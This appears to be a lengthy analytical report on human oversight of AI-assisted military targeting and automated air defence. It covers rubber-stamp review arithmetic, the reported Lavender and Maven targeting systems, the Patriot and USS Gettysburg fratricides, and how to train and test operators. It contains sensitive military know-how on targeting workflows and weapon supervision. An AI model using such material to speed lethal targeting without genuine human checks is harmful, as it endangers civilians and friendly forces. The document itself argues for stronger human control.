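Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 60 of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the 900 sound ones, which is 45. Of the 895 targets this reviewer approves, 40 are wrong, or 4.5 per cent. A reviewer who rejects the same 45 sound targets but catches only 10 wrong ones approves 945, of which 90 are wrong, or 9.5 per cent. With no review, 10 per cent would be wrong.

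| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected | Sound targets rejected | Targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Catches 60 errors | 60 | 45 | 895 | 4.5% |
| Catches 10 errors | 10 | 45 | 945 | 9.5% |
| Rejects 105 targets at random | about 10 | about 95 | 895 | 10% |

A reviewer who checks targets carefully and one who rejects them at random can approve the same number. So a headquarters that cites 105 rejections as proof of human control has shown very little. It needs to know how many of the rejected targets were wrong and how many wrong targets were approved. It can learn this only by re-examining a sample of targets with better evidence, or by planting known errors among the targets sent for review.

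Nominating more targets can cancel out the benefit of careful review. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 60 of them and misses 40. If software raises the number of nominations to 3,000 and the reviewer misses the same share of errors, 120 wrong targets get through, more than were on the original list before review. The error rate after review is unchanged, but if the targets are people, 80 more of them face attack by mistake.

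### What is known about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

In November 2023 the Israeli military said that it used a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to help generate targets quickly, and that a person checked each recommendation. Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machine could produce 100 in a day.

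The most serious claims come from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers alleged that software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the military approved its use knowing that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure that it was a man.

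The military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Those rules don't show how long officers actually spent on each target. The officers' accounts are detailed and several of them agree, but outsiders have not been able to check them against logs.

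If the allegation is accurate, such a check could achieve little, as the target-review arithmetic shows. Suppose ten of the 100 people wrongly nominated are women. An officer who checks only that each target is male will catch those ten and approve the other 90, who may be relatives, neighbours or people with the same name as a fighter. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes per name, the review would take almost 6,200 hours.

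Several facts that would settle the matter are not public: how many of the marked people became approved targets, what evidence officers could see, how many names they rejected, and how many of those rejections were right. After a name is approved, someone must also establish that the person is at the location and assess how many civilians the strike would kill. An error in any of these steps, including the approval, can make the attack unlawful.

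### What is known about American use

American officials have been more open about using such software than about how well people check it. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said that people checked the software's proposals at each step. Bloomberg also described an operator in an exercise who could sign off 80 targets an hour with the Maven system, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour, or one every two minutes, without it. The software may have saved time on clerical work and left as much time for thought as before, but the rate alone is not enough to tell.

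In March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. The Washington Post reported, citing unnamed people, that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. It remains unknown how long people spent on each proposal, what they compared it with and how many errors they caught.

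Cooper and the Israeli military both give assurances that a person makes the final decision, but a person also made the final decision in Holbrook's experiment. Bode argues that practices like these gradually determine what governments accept as enough human control, whatever they say in treaty talks. If so, a review that takes seconds could become the accepted standard without any state publicly defending it.

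### Asking for a human judgement first

The best-supported change to the workflow is to let people judge before they see the machine's answer. In two experiments by Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024), participants judged defendants' guilt with support from a supposed AI. Incorrect support harmed their judgements more when they saw it before making their own. This fits the double counting described above, because someone who has already weighed the missing signal is less likely to treat the red symbol as new evidence.

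Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer is not enough by itself. Holbrook's participants also judged first, and most gave way when the robot's answer differed from theirs. The workflow therefore has to control what happens after a disagreement. It could require reviewers to name a fact that justifies switching to the machine's answer, and a second person could look at every such case. Headquarters can also use the record of first judgements to check whether the software helps. If reviewers switch to the machine's answer 50 times and were right the first time in 30 of those cases, the software is making the review worse.

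Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested related designs with 199 people, such as making them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion or making them wait for it. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they only received explanations. They also liked the most effective designs least, so commanders should expect operators to complain about them.

An officer with an hour for each target can easily judge first. The gun's operator has only 11 seconds to spare on a single drone, so a first judgement that took longer would use up the margin. A quicker option is to show the operator the track, the flight plans and the camera picture for a few seconds before the red symbol appears. The classifier needs eight seconds to produce its label anyway, and the operator could spend some of that time looking at this information.

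### Requiring independent evidence

A reviewer who rereads the data the software used will tend to repeat its mistake. A rule could require the reviewer to cite at least one source the software did not use before approving its output. If a system marked someone as a militant because of his phone contacts, another list of his phone contacts would not count. The students in the 1999 flight experiment followed wrong advice even though their instruments contradicted it, so the reviewer has to record what the second source showed, rather than merely have access to it.

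A second reviewer could help in the same way. If two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of errors independently, they let 16 of the 100 wrong targets through. They also reject more sound targets, with about 812 of the 900 surviving both reviews. Roughly 2 per cent of the approved targets are then wrong. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and agrees with it, 40 wrong targets still get through. Skitka and colleagues found in a later experiment that two-person crews made about as many automation errors as people working alone. The second reviewer should therefore start from the evidence without seeing the first verdict.

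The case for an independent source of information rests more on this reasoning than on trials in targeting centres. It is still strong, because reviewers cannot find an error that does not show in the available data, however carefully they look.

### Capping approvals and rotating staff

A cap on the number of approvals limits the pressure from long target lists. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one officer can do 48 in an eight-hour shift, and 1,000 nominations need about 21 shifts. The commander must then find enough officers, wait or cut the list. Without a cap, officers could instead spend less time on each target, and nobody would have to announce the change.

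However, a cap only ensures that reviewers have time. A reviewer can spend ten minutes reading a machine-written summary and learn nothing that would expose an error. The right cap also depends on the target, since an isolated radar needs less checking than a flat in a city. The experiments do not give a figure, so each headquarters has to find out how fast its own reviewers can work before they begin to miss errors. A cap makes less sense for the gun, because the enemy decides how many drones arrive. The equivalent for the gun is the limit on how many objects one operator may supervise.

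Rotating operators helps with fatigue and drifting attention. Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection worsened after about 20 minutes, and Norman Mackworth's wartime research on radar watch-keeping had already found that people miss more signals after the first half hour. But changing the gun's operator every 20 minutes would mean 35 handovers in a 12-hour night, and each new operator starts without knowing the situation. Longer turns, with a few minutes of overlap when both operators watch, may work better. The base should also avoid handovers during a raid. Rotation does not reduce the influence of a recommendation, because a rested operator can be as ready to believe a red symbol as a tired one.

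### Keeping people actively involved

To be usefully involved, operators have to do some of the thinking. Choosing the next target, comparing two tracks or predicting which object will enter the sector first all require them to understand the situation. Pressing a key every few minutes to prove they are awake does not make them more aware of the raid.

Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) had participants do the automated monitoring task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of a session. The participants noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. On a quiet night, the gun's operator could likewise classify objects by hand for ten minutes every hour, with automatic fire off and the classifier's labels hidden. The log would also record how often the operator and the classifier disagreed. This method takes staff time and slows the response somewhat, and a commander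 who expects an attack at any moment may not accept it.

The National Academies want ways of working that reduce workload and still keep people engaged, but these aims conflict. A second experiment by Skitka and colleagues suggests that accountability is an easy addition that could help. People who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. The benefit depended on what they had to account for, so an officer whose superiors ask only how many targets he or she approved will learn to approve more.

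For desk review, it makes sense to secure an independent source first, then hide the machine's verdict until the reviewer has made a judgement, and then cap the review rate at what those steps allow. If a commander sets the rate first, reviewers will have to drop the checks they no longer have time for. For the gun, it is better to start with a single dedicated operator and a display that leaves the choice of target to that person.

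## Training operators and commanders to intervene

Air-defence crews have shot down friendly aircraft when they could have held fire, and investigators have attributed this partly to what the crews had practised. The best-documented cases are two shootdowns by American Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and one by the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* in 2024. Equipment and procedures also failed in all three, so training planners have to work out which errors practice could have prevented.

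### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Just before midnight on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, while a Patriot crew nearby watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment received no reply to a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both people on board.

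The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms.

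The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew that had met such a false alarm in an exercise might have used part of the minute to check whether the object kept moving like a missile. Waiting was risky because a real missile would have hit the battery, so the crew needed to know how likely such an attack was. Shukla (2026) writes in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that anti-radiation missiles were thought to pose no threat in the region.

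After this shootdown, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before a missile could launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution contributed to the second shootdown. After an order to bring the launchers to "ready", an interceptor was unintentionally launched at a false missile track. Its seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

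The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust its software, suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

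Trainers could have explained the danger with simple arithmetic. If the software recognised every real missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would produce about two false missiles over 41,000 flights. Alongside the nine real missiles, that would make nearly one missile symbol in five false. An operator told only that the software is right about 99.995 per cent of friendly flights would not expect so many false symbols.

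### USS *Gettysburg* in December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. The group had spent several hours fighting off drones and missiles from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The cruiser's crew then mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. According to Shukla's chronology, they fired the first missile about a minute after detecting the aircraft and the second about 40 seconds later. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second passed just behind the other jet.

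*Gettysburg*'s IFF equipment had failed an average of eleven times a day during the previous week. It failed five more times in the five hours before the shootdown, and nobody reported this to the strike group. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know the equipment was not working. They could therefore mistake a missing friendly reply for evidence of an enemy, as the Patriot crew had in 2003. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been down for about three hours that evening, and that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

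The carrier's approach controllers knew the first jet was friendly because it had checked in with them. Investigators quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but failed to give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the same failure, along with too little joint training and a lack of cohesion.

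The finding about information and time is fair to the group but less fair to the cruiser's captain, because much of the information was on another ship and he had about a minute. The investigators acknowledged that he had low situation awareness and his team could not help him regain it, but they still held him responsible. The group had much more time, counting the preceding days, when people could have reported the IFF failures and circulated the flying plan.

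The group was also slow to react once firing began. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the screen had shown an enemy missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the officer watching the battle on the admiral's behalf gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

A later case cannot yet be compared in this way. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. The incident was then still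 under investigation. If a pilot fired, the case would provide little evidence about crews who supervise an automated missile battery.

The table separates the faults in the three earlier shootdowns.

| Kind of fault | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | F/A-18, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and equipment | Criteria for missiles too broad; aircraft's IFF faulty; one set of IFF codes missing | Interference created a false missile track | IFF and Link 16 unreliable; known faults in the Aegis combat system's software |
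| Display and information | A missile symbol, and no wider picture of the air traffic | The officer did not know, or forgot, that the batteries were in automatic mode | The jets appeared as unknown objects, and the watch did not know that IFF had failed |
| Procedure | Return routes took no account of Patriot positions | Standby launchers combined with automatic fire | Faults not reported; flying plan not fully shared |
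| Training | Fast reactions and trust, with no practice on false alarms | The same habits of trust | Seven of the previous 45 days spent with the strike group |

### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley argues that the US Army trusted Patriot naively, did not prepare its crews to supervise it, and did not accept that supervising an almost autonomous weapon is a different job from operating one by hand. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army complacent. It then shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced people, although an automated system often demands more skill. Crews learned drills by rote until they qualified for duty. In Hawley's view, this left them, like the software, able to handle expected situations but not unusual ones.

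He had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some reason to see the shootdowns as confirmation. But the British board and the Defense Science Board, which had no earlier prediction to defend, also criticised training that taught the crews to trust the system.

After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees to query the system about how it had classified an object. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still not much longer and that operators moved to other posts before they became truly proficient. If operators needed 12 months to become proficient and left after 18, for example, they would be proficient for only their last six months, and a base with steady turnover would have one proficient operator in every three.

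### A training sequence for the gun's crew

A training programme for the counter-drone gun can have six stages, each building on the one before. The first should give trainees a mental model of how the gun fails. The instructor shows them a track, the weather and the state of the identification signal, and asks them to predict the classifier's label before they see it. They learn, for example, that the software treats a missing signal as strong evidence of an enemy, even though the signal may be missing only because the base's own receiver is broken. By the end of this stage, they should be able to say when a red symbol needs checking and what they would check.

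Trainees then need many hours of ordinary use. Someone who still has to search for the flight plans has little attention left for judging an object. Trainees also need to see plenty of correct classifications, or they will not recognise an odd one. After this stage, an operator should be able to handle a quiet shift and a simple raid, and to state the gun's mode and next target at any moment. Before 2003, the Army's mistake was roughly to end training at this stage and declare the crews ready.

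The instructor next seeds exercises with failures, without warning the operators. The failures should vary. The gun might label a friendly drone hostile or an attacker a bird, a track might have no object behind it, the identification receiver might be dead, or the screen might show the previous night's flight plans. Operators should learn to notice conflicting evidence, consult a source that the fault does not affect, and work out what has failed.

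The failures have to be frequent at first. If the gun misclassified one object in 200 and an exercise contained 40 objects, trainees would see an error only once in five exercises on average. But trainees who find an error in every session will come to expect one, and not every real shift will have one. Later exercises should therefore contain one error or none.

An operator who notices an error also has to act before the gun fires, so in the fourth stage operators practise refusing shots at the pace of a real raid. They refuse object 14 while the gun keeps firing at the attackers behind it. In some runs, an officer on the telephone wrongly tells them to let the gun fire, and they have to object in a few words. In other runs, the officer is right to tell them this. They also rehearse what to do after a wrong shot, because *Gettysburg*'s second missile followed the first by only 40 seconds.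 An operator who completes this stage should be able to stop one shot in time, give the reason aloud, and prevent a mistake from being repeated.

The whole team then trains together, including the air-defence centre and the neighbouring unit that flies the drones. *Gettysburg* and the carrier had done some joint training, but one strike group official told investigators that they had spent only two days at sea as a group. They had worked through a list and had no chance to find out what did not work and try something else. For the base, a useful exercise would have the neighbouring unit launch an unplanned flight while the data link is down. The team should be able to tell the operator about the flight by telephone before the gun fires, and anyone who sees a friendly aircraft under attack should be able to stop the firing with one agreed phrase.

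In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, retired cruiser captain Kevin Eyer describes why the phrase should be spoken. He writes that one of *Gettysburg*'s operators identified the jet from its radar emissions and apparently reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer wrote before the Navy published its findings and did not name his sources, so this detail is uncertain. Teams can still practise for such a failure simply by requiring a spoken warning and a spoken reply.

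Crews repeat the last stage after each software change because an update can remove some of the classifier's errors and introduce others. An operator who learned the old version may then check the wrong objects. Crews should replay old errors on the new version, practise catching its new ones, and be able to predict how its behaviour differs. If the supplier issued an update every two weeks and retraining took a day, each operator would spend 26 days a year on it. Four larger updates a year would take only four days but would leave known errors in place for longer. Urgent fixes therefore need to be released sooner, with a short briefing and tighter limits on the gun.

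### Whether experience of failures changes behaviour

Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tested the idea behind seeded failures. In their experiment, 24 people managed a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Only some participants met wrong diagnoses during training. They later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice than the others did, but some participants still followed a wrong recommendation. The experiment was small, and it gives better evidence that this training makes people check more than that it helps them catch more errors.

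A later experiment raises doubts about whether the benefit lasts and carries over to new errors. Juergen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. The automation was fully reliable for one group, missed faults for another, and misdiagnosed them for a third. A week later, all three groups faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The groups trusted the automation to different degrees after training, but those differences disappeared during the test session.

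Practising with attackers that the gun's software misses may therefore do little to prepare an operator for a friendly drone that it classifies as hostile. Hawley saw a similar limit in operational tests of new Patriot software, where incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when a test departed from its script and crews met something they had not trained for. Instructors should leave a few kinds of failure out of the training and introduce them later, to test whether operators have learned to check evidence or only to recognise the failures they have practised.

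Seeing a system make errors can also lead people to reject its good advice. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, the students distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation increased their trust even when the aid was unreliable. This supports teaching trainees why a system errs before exposing them to planted errors, but the explanation needs to make clear when the errors will occur, or it may only reassure them.

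Instructors can recognise needless overrides only if they count both the shots operators were right to stop and those they were wrong to stop. Suppose an exercise contains 95 attackers and five friendly drones, and two operators each save four of the friendly drones. The first also stops shots at five attackers, and the second stops shots at 40. The first has learned to tell the objects apart, while the second has mostly become suspicious. None of these experiments involved weapon crews in combat, so instructors at each base have to use their own exercises to find out which kind of operator their training produces.

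### What commanders have to practise

Commanders rarely press the stop button, but they set the gun's limits, choose when to activate it and decide what happens to people who overrule it. A commander who only attends a demonstration of the gun working well learns little about how to make these decisions.

Commanders who set limits need to practise predicting how a precaution will interact with the system's modes. Keeping launchers on standby was a reasonable precaution in 2003, but with the system in automatic mode, an order to prepare the launchers had the effect of an order to fire. After the second shootdown, the Air Force overcorrected by taking away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so this effectively put Patriot out of action. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles after that.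 In an exercise, the gun's commander should write an order, predict what the gun will do under it in several raids, and then watch a simulation of those raids.

The decision to activate a weapon depends on the condition of everything around it. The *Truman* group worked by "command by negation", under which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior stops them. Shukla argues that this suits a force with a clear picture of its surroundings and working equipment, and that the group should have tightened its procedures once IFF and the data links became unreliable. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted in his comments on the investigation that he had failed to assess the group's total accumulated risk.

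Such risk is easy to underestimate because each fault looks small. Suppose a base recognises friendly aircraft by three independent means (IFF, a data link and flight plans), and each misses one aircraft in ten. Together, the three would miss one in 1,000. With one out of service, the base would miss one in 100, and with two out, one in ten. If 30 aircraft returned with two out of service, the base would fail to recognise three of them on average. During an exercise, an instructor can report such faults to a commander one at a time and see when the commander requires approval for each shot or switches off automatic fire.

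Commanders also need practice in reviewing decisions. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready", because he had not stopped the engagement after the missile launched. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training and superiors had taught them. In a review exercise, the commander could be shown only the operator's screen, at its original speed, and judge the decision before learning what the object was. The exercises should include correct and mistaken refusals to fire, and shots that the operator should have stopped.

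Navy officials say they took action against those involved in the *Gettysburg* case but will not give details. The captain finished his tour and handed over command in January 2025, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025). There are privacy reasons for the secrecy, but it leaves other crews unable to tell whether the Navy penalised anyone for failing to speak up.

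### Poor displays and too little time

Training has advantages over redesign. A base can change its exercises within weeks, and the British board's account suggests that better training might have saved the Tornado with the existing equipment. But training only helps operators use information they can get. If a friendly drone and an attacker look identical on the screen and the operator has no other information, practice cannot teach the operator to distinguish them. An operator choosing at random which shots to stop would have to stop about 76 of 95 shots at attackers to save four of five friendly drones.

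Time similarly limits what training can achieve. The gun's time budget allows 39 seconds in total, including 25 for understanding and deciding. If training cut those 25 seconds to 18, the operator could handle drones flying at up to 62.5 metres per second instead of about 51. But even with that training, a 20-second call to the neighbouring unit would bring the total to 52 seconds, two more than the operator has. Against an object flying at 300 metres per second, even a well-trained operator would be too late.

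The American advocacy group ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, not operator problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. That last claim is too strong for software. The Navy told reporters it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the *Gettysburg* shootdown, along with 15 training initiatives. But Hawley agrees that weapons procurement usually leaves most evaluation until the design is nearly finished, when there is rarely money or time to change it.

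He is also pessimistic about training. After decades with Patriot, he no longer knows what "adequately trained" would mean for someone who has to stay alert through long, uneventful hours and then intervene correctly within a minute. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. His doubts are a reason to use exercises to find design faults as well as to improve operators. More practice may help a single trainee who misses a failure planted in an exercise, but if well-trained operators keep missing the same one, the project should change the display, lengthen the gun's waiting time or forbid automatic fire in that situation.

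## Testing whether people can really intervene

Testers need to find out whether an operator six hours into a night shift would notice that object 14 is friendly and refuse it before the counter-drone gun fires. A supplier who presses the "refuse target" control on an empty range shows only that the circuit works. Testers have to put trained crews, with the real display and software, through realistic raids in which some of the gun's classifications are wrong. Boardman and McNeish expect many of the acceptance tests for NATO's sample requirements to take this form, with users working in a live or simulated environment while testers measure both their performance and the system's.

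### Choosing scenarios and planting failures

Testers should fix the pass mark before the first trial, because people who have seen the results can choose a threshold that the results meet. The pass mark might require operators to save at least 95 per cent of the friendly drones that the gun misclassifies and stop no more than 10 per cent of the justified shots.

The scenarios should include everything the weapon might do wrong in service. In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues describe an urban base under attack from car bombs disguised as civilian traffic. A guard can order rapid-fire guns to fire at vehicles in a defined zone near the gate, but the base cannot keep its own staff entirely out of that zone. The guard may mistake an innocent driver for a bomber, let a bomber through, or fire at the right car while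 a colleague is standing behind it. A test with only bombers on an otherwise empty street would reveal only the failures to stop a bomber.

Four traffic patterns, three kinds of weather, five kinds of failure and two states of the data link make 120 combinations, and few projects could run them all with many crews. Twenty well-chosen runs are enough to cover every pair of conditions, such as rain with a dead link. But some accidents happen only when several conditions occur together, as in the Tornado shootdown, so testers should add a few larger combinations based on past accidents and on what an enemy might try.

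The way testers plant a failure affects how easy it is to find. If they change the classifier's output from "friendly" to "hostile", the screen may show a red symbol beside a normal identification signal, and the operator can spot the error from the contradiction. It is better to fly a friendly drone with its transmitter switched off and let the gun's classifier misidentify it without tampering. In a live trial, the testers have to disconnect the firing circuit and have the screen show simulated shots.

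People who do not work for the supplier should choose which failures to include in the test, and nobody in the cabin should know when to expect them. The test should use mostly objects that the gun classifies correctly, because otherwise an operator who refuses every target would get a perfect score.

How to test also depends on the kind of software. NATO's December 2025 report on human control distinguishes between planning and search algorithms, deep learning, and generative AI. A program with fixed rules normally gives the same output whenever testers replay a recording. A targeting assistant built on a generative model may rank or word its recommendations differently each time, so testers have to repeat the run and save what the operator saw in each one.

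### Recording each step of an intervention

To save a misclassified drone, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, use the right control and do so in time. Testers should record these steps separately. The table shows invented results for 60 planted errors. In each, the gun classified a friendly drone as hostile.

| Step | Drones | Share of the 60 | Where to look if many are lost here |
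|---|---|---|---|
| The operator notices that something is wrong | 56 | 93% | Prominence of the evidence; other duties |
| The operator works out that the drone is friendly | 50 | 83% | Access to flight plans; training |
| The operator refuses that target and no other | 46 | 77% | Layout of the controls |
| The refusal takes effect before the gun fires | 39 | 65% | The gun's waiting time; delays in the link |

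A supplier could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 93 per cent for this gun, although it would have fired at 21 of the 60 friendly drones.

Noticing is the hardest step to observe. Testers can ask operators to say aloud what they are checking, but talking takes time and may make people more careful, so testers should do this in only some runs. In the others, they can rely on which screens the operator opened, whom the operator called and, if they have eye-tracking equipment, where the operator looked.

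Average response times can also mislead if they cover only successful refusals. If the 39 successful refusals took 30 seconds on average, that figure leaves out the 21 drones for which the operator acted too late, chose the wrong action or did nothing. The testers should report in how many of the 60 cases the operator refused in time, and give the average only as additional information.

### Freezing the exercise

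Testers also need to measure situation awareness directly, because an operator can correctly refuse a target by luck, or understand the situation and still press the wrong key. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), testers freeze a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict and blank the screens. The operator answers questions about the situation from memory, and the simulation resumes. Testers compare the answers with the simulator's record of that moment.

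Testers can take the questions straight from the list of what the operator must know. For the gun, they could test perception by asking which objects are sending no identification signal, comprehension by asking which "hostile" object matches a friendly flight plan, and projection by asking which object the gun will fire at next and in how many seconds. They have to decide beforehand how exact an answer must be, for instance correct to within five seconds. If operators get 90 per cent of the perception questions right but only 40 per cent of the projection questions, adding a countdown to the display would probably help more than enlarging the symbols.

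The questions can also influence what operators look at next. An operator who has just been asked which object matches a flight plan will look at the flight plans when the screens come back on. Testers can limit this by drawing questions at random from the whole list and by freezing uneventful moments as well as critical ones. They should measure response times in separate runs, since a freeze gives the operator time to think. They also need another method for trials with real aircraft, which they can't freeze.

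The usual alternative is to ask questions in real time. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed in the 1990s, the displays stay on. The operator accepts a question and then answers it, and the testers time both steps. Slow acceptance suggests a high workload, while a slow answer suggests the operator had to search for the information. Operators get credit for knowing where to look, which is reasonable for facts that nobody needs to memorise. But a question during a raid distracts them from it. They may also put off the question until the pressure drops, in which case the testers learn least about the busiest moments.

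Self-ratings are the cheapest method. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much they had to give, and how well they understood what was happening. But people cannot report what they do not know they have missed. The operator in the opening case might have rated their understanding highly until somebody explained whose drone it was. A 2020 meta-analysis by Endsley found that such ratings diverge from objective measures. They are still worth collecting alongside a freeze because they show how confident operators are. An operator who is wrong about the next target but sure of being right is more dangerous than one who is wrong but has doubts, because the one with doubts may call someone to check.

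Endsley's 2021 review of objective measures found SAGAT more sensitive than SPAM. But she invented SAGAT, and the dispute with the Army researchers over her averages concerns the same body of work. A project with enough simulator time should therefore try both methods on its own crews. Neither method can replace counting the drones saved, because past studies have found only a loose link between awareness and performance.

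### How many trials a claim needs

If operators catch all ten planted failures in a trial, that is only weak evidence that they can intervene reliably, because operators who miss one failure in five would still catch all ten about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators miss fewer than 5 per cent, the project needs 59 independent trials without a miss. If operators missed exactly 5 per cent, the chance of no miss in n trials would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 59, where it is 4.8 per cent. Operators who miss 5 per cent or more would therefore pass such a test at most one time in 20. The project needs 93 trials if the rule allows one miss and 124 if it allows two.

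| Misses allowed | Independent trials needed | Chance of passing if operators really miss 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |

The figures in the last column are a reason to plan a larger test than the minimum. Operators who miss only 2 per cent are easily good enough, but they would fail the 59-trial test seven times in ten. The project might then redesign a display that didn't need changing.

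The testers also have to choose the rule for passing before they start. If they plan 59 trials with no misses allowed, but add 34 after a single miss to reach the 93 that permit one, they give operators two chances to pass. Operators who miss exactly 5 per cent of the time would then pass about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5.

A similar calculation applies to needless overrides. To show with the same confidence that operators stop fewer than 10 per cent of justified shots, the project could present 200 attackers, of whom the operators may wrongly spare at most 12. Tighter limits require many more trials. To show that operators miss fewer than 1 per cent of the gun's errors, the project would need 299 independent trials with no misses.

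### Why one crew cannot supply 59 trials

These figures assume that trials are independent, but trials with the same crew aren't. Suppose four crews in five catch every misclassified drone, while the fifth has misunderstood a symbol and catches none, so the miss rate across the force is 20 per cent. If testers run all 59 trials with one crew chosen at random, there is an 80 per cent chance that they will see no misses and report a miss rate below 5 per cent for the whole force.

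Less extreme differences between crews matter too. Statisticians often make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per crew and ρ measures how similar the results within a crew are, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). With six crews, ten trials each and a ρ of 0.2, the 60 trials provide about as much information as 21 independent ones (60 ÷ 2.8). If nobody missed anything, 21 trials would show only that the miss rate is below about 13 per cent.

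The cleanest solution is to test 59 crews once each, but few armies could spare that many for a single gun. A force with only 12 crews can test them all, which removes doubt about untested crews until people change posts. Otherwise, the project should use as many crews as it can get, give each a few trials, and publish the results by crew so that a weak one stands out.

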